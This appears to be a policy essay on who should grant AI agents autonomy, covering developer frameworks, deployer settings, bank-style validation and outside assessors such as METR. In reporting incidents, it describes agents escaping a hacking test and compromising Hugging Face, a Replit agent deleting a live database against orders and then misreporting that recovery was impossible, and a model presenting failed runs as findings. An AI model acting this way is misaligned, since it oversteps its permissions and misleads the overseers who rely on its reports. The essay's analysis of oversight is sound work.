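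Google DeepMind's safeguard requirements depend on the type of risk. If a model could help someone build a weapon, the company requires safeguards against misuse before external release but not before internal use. If a model is very good at AI research, the company also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, though not for further development.

All these rules start from what a model can do. The insurer's question is about an agent that has gained a new permission but is otherwise unchanged, and OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering that case. Under that framework, a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model can trigger a new review, but only if the change might plausibly take the model past a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address.

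Anthropic has also promised Claude that it will aim to give the model more autonomy as trust increases. The promise appears in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and which it uses in training. Anthropic expects to widen the range of things AI systems may do on their own as people become better able to trust the systems' values and behaviour, but it regards giving them irrevocable power over high-stakes matters as a much bigger step. In the meantime, it asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, partly because flawed training could leave a model with bad values that it does not recognise as bad.

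Under its constitution for Claude, Anthropic would decide when trust had increased enough to give Claude more autonomy. Hospitals extend trust to trainee doctors in a similar way, but they have a written description of each task. The constitution has no list of activities Claude might take over, no standard of evidence for each, and no date on which a permission lapses.

### What only the developer can do

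The developer can stop a dangerous model before anyone outside the company uses it, and OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026. A few weeks earlier, its agents had broken out of a test of their hacking ability and compromised systems at Hugging Face. There were also early signs that a new model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.)

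OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring. Detectors now scan the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to halt the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. An outside assessor could recommend this system, but only the developer could build it and run it during training.

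The developer can also fix the faults it finds. If the claims agent misreads invoices from certain clinics, the insurer can send those invoices to a person, but the developer can retrain the model and correct the fault for every customer.

A developer with many customers could gather evidence much faster than any one of them. Fifty insurers the size of this one would handle two million claims a year between them. Collecting 300,000 claims without a failure, enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, would take them about eight weeks, compared with seven and a half years for one insurer. The insurers would have to share outcomes as well as logs, and use the same version of the agent. I know of no better source of evidence about faults in the shared model, but the pooled record would reveal little about a fault caused by one insurer's unusual policy wording.

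The developer's view of its own systems still has gaps. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered all the training and internal work in which models used tools. As AI systems do more of a developer's research, they will also produce more of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic says that once AI can automate research on a large scale, a risk assessment should consider whether the models have manipulated much of the key evidence.

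### Revenue and rivals

An agent that needs a person to approve every payment saves an insurer less money, so its developer can charge less for it. The same is true of AI products in general, and large sums are at stake. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its sale of shares, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it would delay its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he saw some tension between selling shares and safety.

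A developer has reasons for caution too. One bad fault could affect all fifty insurers in the same week, and the developer could lose most of them as customers. But a developer's concern for its reputation protects customers best against failures they notice and can trace to the product. It gives less protection against small overpayments that nobody reports, or against harm to people who never bought anything from the developer.

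Competition makes caution harder to sustain. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of risk. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

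Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company stopped while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that stopped would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

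Anthropic still makes two narrower commitments to delay, both for models able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. It will delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds, and neither is likely to hold in a close race among several companies. The company says it may still pause in other circumstances.

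The argument depends on what rivals would do during a pause. If they would carry on at full speed with weaker protections, a long pause by one company might well increase the total risk. The argument is much weaker if a pause by a leading company would put pressure on the others or prompt governments to act. OpenAI's two-week pause in August is some evidence that a company can manage a short pause on its own, but it is little help in judging whether one could manage a year.

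The other two frameworks make similar allowances. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may take into account that similar models with few protections are already available. Each rule is reasonable for one company acting alone, but together they allow the least careful developer to lower the standard for everyone else.

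On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

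The number of signatures is not evidence about how safe Anthropic's models are, and singling out one company is a little odd when its rivals have similar escape clauses. The complaint about February is still serious. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected the sacrifice might become too large.

### Marking their own work

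A developer that writes its own standard can also rewrite it. Anthropic revised its policy four times between the February rewrite and July 2026, and three of those revisions changed how it defines a dangerous level of capability. In July it specified that AI would not have reached the threshold for automated research if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and has proved hard to define. This may be correct, and a standard that nobody can apply needs changing, but Anthropic was redefining a threshold that it had to meet itself.

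Anthropic has tried to make self-serving judgements harder to hide. At least 200 employees see each unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in limited circumstances, such as when the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Developers have recently let in more outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups as the company's embedded evaluators.

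Internal checks work only if managers heed them. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks, its preparedness team, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders have no good way to check, which is a problem if the public is supposed to rely on the team's work.

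OpenAI's handling of Astra is a fairer test of letting developers assess their own models, because the company reached a conclusion that went against its own interests. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that the model had met the Critical threshold. Its framework requires it to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the strictest controls, while much other work stayed paused. OpenAI then set out the stronger safeguards under which it would release the model. It had decided that the model met the threshold, chosen the safeguards and judged them sufficient. Each judgement may have been right, but a company that wanted to release the model regardless could have gone through the same steps. Boeing's employees were in a similar position when they did much of the certification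 work on the 737 MAX.

### The White House Accord

The American government's main response to the incidents of 2026 was to ask developers to check themselves more thoroughly. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control.

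1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They should also prevent models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

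The accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and left open the possibility of making some of the measures law later. Basu reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord also has no rules on who may serve as the outside assessor, so a company could choose a lenient one.

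The board committee is the layer that most directly addresses the conflict of interest. It could help when managers are tempted to suppress bad news, because if the internal checkers and the outside auditor report directly to the board, an executive who wants to launch a product can't block their warnings.

However, the directors still represent the company. Patients harmed when a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers are not shareholders and have no vote on the board. Delaying a launch costs the company revenue immediately, while much of the benefit goes to strangers. Directors who are independent of management still face this conflict, and directors who own shares have a personal stake in it. A committee is also too slow for some decisions. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to respond to a serious alarm, so directors can set the rules for such cases and review the decisions afterwards,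 but cannot make them in time.

OpenAI's record is a reason to expect modest results. Its 2025 framework already let the board's Safety and Security Committee review decisions and demand reports, and let the board reverse those decisions. The company's agents still attacked Hugging Face the following year. But the committee may never have heard about the gaps in monitoring, in which case the accord's reporting lines would have helped.

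### Who sets the yardstick?

If one developer would lose too much by stopping alone, several might agree to stop together. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI promised proposals that would combine agreements among developers with government action to monitor them and change their incentives. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

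Such an agreement needs a measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

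The measure has some advantages. It is easy to calculate, changes gradually as models improve, and does not require anyone to write a new exam each time models master the old one.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems to me the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at the limit could keep improving its agents that way. OpenAI paused this kind of training in August. In September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that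 developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on their most advanced models.

A developer that relies mainly on learning from text would reach a perplexity limit sooner than one that relies on reinforcement learning, so each has a commercial reason to favor a particular measure. Kaplan's objections may be sound, and Pachocki may have chosen perplexity only because it is simple, but both work for companies that the limit would bind. Someone would also have to choose the text, run the measurement and check that a company had submitted its strongest model.

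A limit on capability would not settle the insurer's question, since the claims agent's perplexity would be the same with or without permission to pay. For the larger risks, Anthropic's own policy says the best arrangement is probably for third parties, rather than the developers themselves, to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

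## Should the organisation that uses the system decide?

Deployers already make most everyday decisions about autonomy, usually by changing a setting. A programmer who starts a coding agent chooses whether it must ask before it edits a file or runs a command, and the insurer can choose how much its agent may pay without asking. Neither needs a certificate, and often nobody writes down the reasons.

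### Permission settings in practice

The best data on these choices come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so their settings apply to a lot of work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It also used a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message.

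People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

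The longest turns also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were granting autonomy for reasons other than new capability. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

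The study cannot show whether the users' trust was deserved. That would require counting the mistakes among the actions users let through and assessing their consequences. The closest evidence in the study comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic sells Claude Code.

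The interruptions are weaker evidence of careful supervision than they seem. Users interrupted to supply missing context or a correction in only 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive in another 17%. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns, which could address most of the agent's mistakes or a small fraction of them. The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect who kept using the agent, since someone whose files it damaged in the tenth session may quit before the 750th.

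Among the customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Anthropic therefore advises governments not to require a person to approve every action, and would rather they focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. That seems sensible for software, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, because a user can run the code to see if it works. But Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in finance, law or medicine may take much more effort.

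### What the deployer knows

The insurer knows how serious its different errors are. A $60 overpayment is a nuisance, but a week's delay in paying a traveller stranded abroad could be serious. The insurer can set a high limit for lost luggage and none for medical bills, and change either rule the same day. A developer writing one rule for fifty insurers would have to ignore most of these differences.

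Deployers can also test an agent on their own work, and the results may differ a good deal from general benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean it could safely hand over the task.

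The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why that is still a failure. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who could not spot the mistake might have published that finding.

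Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. But on Epoch's own work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. A buyer who relied on the index would have treated the two as interchangeable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard.

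An average score can also hide the fact that a system is ready for a particular task. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hospitals similarly entrust trainees with one activity at a time. A developer or regulator could not easily have made Epoch's decision, because it depended on what Epoch considers an acceptable chart.

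Epoch is an unusual deployer because its business is testing AI models, and a dozen or so tasks is a small sample. But the insurer could copy the method. Its senior claims handlers could write down what makes a decision correct and what a letter to the customer must include, then grade a mixture of the agent's work and their colleagues' without knowing which was which.

### What the deployer's accounts leave out

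The insurer knows its own costs best, but a poor decision can still look good in its accounts. Approving 40,000 claims a year at three minutes each takes 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. If that work costs $40 an hour and all the claims are under the $1,000 limit, removing the approval step saves $80,000 a year.

Now suppose the agent gets one claim in 100 wrong, with half of the errors $300 too high and half $300 too low.

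| | Claims a year | Effect on the insurer | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step removed | 40,000 | Saves $80,000 | None directly |
| Overpayments | 200 | Loses $60,000 | Gain $60,000 |
| Underpayments | 200 | Gains $60,000 | Lose $60,000 |

The insurer ends up $80,000 better off, while 200 customers have lost $300 each. The 400 mistakes leave the insurer's total spending on claims unchanged, so managers who watch only that total won't notice them. Making the insurer liable for underpayments would reduce its gain, but only for the underpayments that customers noticed.

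Some people harmed by an agent have never dealt with its deployer. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's test agents attacked a real software project. The institute was in effect the deployer, and few deployers understand AI models better, but the project's maintainer had no say in how much freedom the institute gave its agents.

Keeping a person in the approval step may not help much, because people tire of approving things that are nearly always right. If the agent makes one error in 1,000 claims, an approver will see an error about once every 50 hours of work. Few people will read the 900th claim as carefully as the first. The approver then corrects fewer errors, the agent's record looks cleaner, and the managers take the clean record as a reason to remove the approver. The insurer is also under pressure to cut costs, and it can't see inside the model, where it might find a reason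 to hesitate.

### The Replit database deletion

A deployer may also be wrong about how much autonomy it has given a system. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

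Lemkin had told the agent it could no longer alter the live database, but it still had the technical means to do so. The insurer's agent could likewise exceed the $1,000 limit if the limit were written only into its instructions. The limit belongs in the payment system, which can reject a larger payment whatever the agent does.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company said it would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not make changes. So the developer, whose product had made the mistake easy, supplied the fix for all its users. The incident doesn't show how often such failures happen, and most public information about it comes from Lemkin's posts and Replit's replies. But it does show that a user can give clear instructions, watch an agent closely for days, and still lack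 control over it.

### How banks check their own models

Banks have a way to let the organisation that uses a system decide without leaving the decision to the people who most want it approved. They use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, price investments and estimate potential losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and another American bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on managing these models.

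The central idea of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which it defines as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. The challengers need the right incentives, enough expertise and enough standing in the bank for managers to listen. Staff who neither built nor use the model, and who gain nothing from its approval, should validate it or at least critically review the validation.

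Validators have three main tasks under the guidance: examining whether the model's design makes sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with what later happened. They should also review each model at least once a year. The business unit that uses the model remains responsible for its risks, a control group can restrict how the unit uses it, and internal auditors check that everybody followed the process.

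At the insurer, the claims department would own the agent, and a validator reporting to the head of risk would decide whether the evidence supported a $1,000 limit. The validator would keep checking samples of payments after the change and could have the limit lowered. This makes the validator responsible for withdrawing permission, which is a weakness of both the autonomy certificate and hospital training programmes.

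SR 11-7 also covers models that a bank buys. The bank should ask the seller for evidence from development and testing, test the model on its own data, and plan for losing access to it. If the seller keeps the model's workings secret, the bank has to rely more on checking how the outputs change with different inputs and on comparing the model with others. An insurer using a commercial AI agent is in much the same position.

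In April 2026 the American bank regulators replaced this guidance with SR 26-2, which gives banks more freedom to match their checks to the risk. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The working arrangement therefore continues for conventional models, but a bank that wants to apply it to an agent like the insurer's must adapt it without specific instructions from regulators.

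Formally independent validators can still give way to pressure. In January 2012 JPMorgan's model review group approved a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of a London-based trading portfolio, which had exceeded its risk limit. One of the model's spreadsheets divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The portfolio later lost about $6.2 billion. The bank's own inquiry in 2013 found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the unit that wanted the model, which suggests they had too little influence to make the traders wait.

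Cost is a simpler obstacle for small deployers. A full-time validator would cost the insurer at least as much as the approver it hopes to do without, so the $80,000 saving would disappear. The arrangement makes more sense for a company that runs many agents, or one whose agents could make mistakes costing far more than a few hundred dollars each.

### What European law requires of deployers

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act puts duties on organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A deployer must

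- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and tell the provider and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

The duty about oversight comes closest to addressing approval fatigue, because an overseer who must approve 160 claims a day may have the authority to stop one but little time to find a reason to. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use such a system. This assessment makes them consider harms that don't appear in their own accounts.

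These duties leave the decision with the deployer, which generally needs no regulator's approval before it gives an agent more autonomy. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. Even then, an agent that pays travel claims would probably fall outside the list.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

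If the insurer and its developer disagreed over the claims agent, they would probably change the contract or end it. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, failed to settle a similar disagreement over lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could attack people without a human approving each strike.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Department used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

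In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that the limits came from the company's understanding of how "these particular models behave". He accepted that the Department made military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier if it wanted one.

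The Department's argument was about authority. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Department. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, and that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep a private veto over lawful operations.

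Both arguments have some merit. The Department knows its missions and answers to elected leaders, but it cannot work out from this how often Claude would mistake a civilian for a soldier. Anthropic may know more about that error rate, but nobody elected it to decide which weapons the country should have. Its restrictions could also be clumsy. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the agency's access.

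Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then directed the Department to label the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes. That label normally concerns dangers such as spying or sabotage.

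Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, under different statutes, and got opposite results. On 27 August the district court in California ruled largely in its favour. The court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and that Anthropic had no back door into models once the Department deployed them. It also said the Department was free to choose another supplier.

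On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other statute by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the label. The majority also said that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the summary of its opinion in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The dissenting judge disagreed about what the statute counts as a supply-chain risk.

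On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

The courts have ruled on the government's treatment of Anthropic but not on whether Claude is fit to control a weapon, and the evidence on that question is still missing. The penalty could still affect what developers tell their customers. A developer will find it much harder to warn a customer that its model is not ready for some task if it could lose its business with that customer's other suppliers as well as the contract itself. If a developer does refuse, a deployer with other suppliers can still go ahead with a different model.

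## How independent are the outside assessors of AI companies?

An outside assessor could have supplied evidence missing from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, such as how often Claude would mistake a civilian for a soldier. But that evidence would have helped only if both sides believed it. Each would have wanted to know who chose and paid the assessor, and who saw the findings before publication.

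Independence has several parts, and an assessor can have some of them without the others. They come down to these questions:

- Does the assessor's income depend on the company it assesses?
- Who chooses the assessor, and who can replace it?
- Who decides what it investigates?
- Can it see what it needs, and can the company take that access away?
- Can the company block or cut what it publishes?
- Do its staff have friends, former colleagues or investments at the company?
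- Does a bad finding stop anything?

An outside assessor's access to a company can conflict with its independence. An assessor that reads only public documents can publish whatever it likes, but it has little to add. Working inside the company lets an assessor learn far more, but also gives it more to lose if the company regrets letting it in.

### METR's pilot with four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public information could appear, METR wrote one public report on all four. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish this report, although it had needed a company's approval under some earlier arrangements. It sent each company a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date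 and made minor edits in response.

The companies kept other kinds of control. Any of them could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of its non-public information. Each could also remove or anonymise information about itself. METR told readers only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

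Letting companies leave silently can make the group look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join such a scheme, five of them have serious problems, and four of those five leave before the end. The published report then covers six companies, only one of which has a serious problem. Readers would put the rate at one in six when it was one in two. All four companies named in METR's report stayed, but under these terms a fifth could have joined and left without readers knowing.

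METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with the AI companies, and that this influenced both the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller judgements. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

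Leaving out a weak, marginal claim is ordinary editing, but the missing comparisons are a bigger loss to someone choosing between developers, such as the insurer picking a model for its claims agent. A reader commented beneath METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems true of any scheme that companies can leave when they like.

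### Reviews that Anthropic could edit or veto

METR has also assessed Anthropic alone several times, on terms that varied a good deal. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own later tests. It also published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, but recommended that readers use the original.

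For a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. The agreement was unpaid, so the assessment would pass a test of independence based only on fees, despite Anthropic's role in the evidence and wording.

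Anthropic had even more control over the October review of its next risk report, as it could veto publication or redact any part of the text. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. METR had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced a new policy on outside evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

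It is hard to know what to conclude from Anthropic not using its veto. Anthropic may have been willing to accept whatever METR wrote, or it may have found nothing in this review worth blocking. METR's staff also knew about the veto while they were writing. The May review is better evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, because it describes an embarrassing mistake by Anthropic that METR could easily have raised in a private email instead.

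### Amodei's pledge and METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training of its models and the finished products. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator and compared the idea with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to start without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

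Negotiating the terms was harder. Stan (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets (*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR two days later. Six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with a level of access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, but it can still require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which information falls into them.

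These categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

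METR's right to complain publicly is its main protection against a company that interprets the redaction categories too broadly. A public complaint would embarrass Anthropic, especially after Amodei's pledge. But METR would have to complain while its staff were working in Anthropic's offices and hoping to return the next year. The pilot's high bar for contesting redactions suggests that METR might save such complaints for serious cases.

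Anthropic itself chose METR, and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic's criteria require an evaluator to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded team can't be fully independent operationally, because it needs the company's computers, building and permission to do its job.

### What readers can check in the November assessment

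METR's 5 November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows that deep access can produce a lot of information, though little of it may reach the public. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

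Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable safety concern if faster progress is dangerous, but the information is also valuable to competitors. An outsider cannot tell whether a given redaction was made for safety or for commercial reasons.

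Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just narrow categories of it, which is a broader right than the October announcement might suggest. The difference may be because the work began two months before the announcement. The next assessment should show whether Anthropic redacts less evidence under the newer terms.

Readers can still check some things, such as how far the main estimate depends on METR's choices. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. To explain the gap between 1.4 and 1.9, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less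 tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers who find neither explanation convincing can put more weight on the 1.4 figure.

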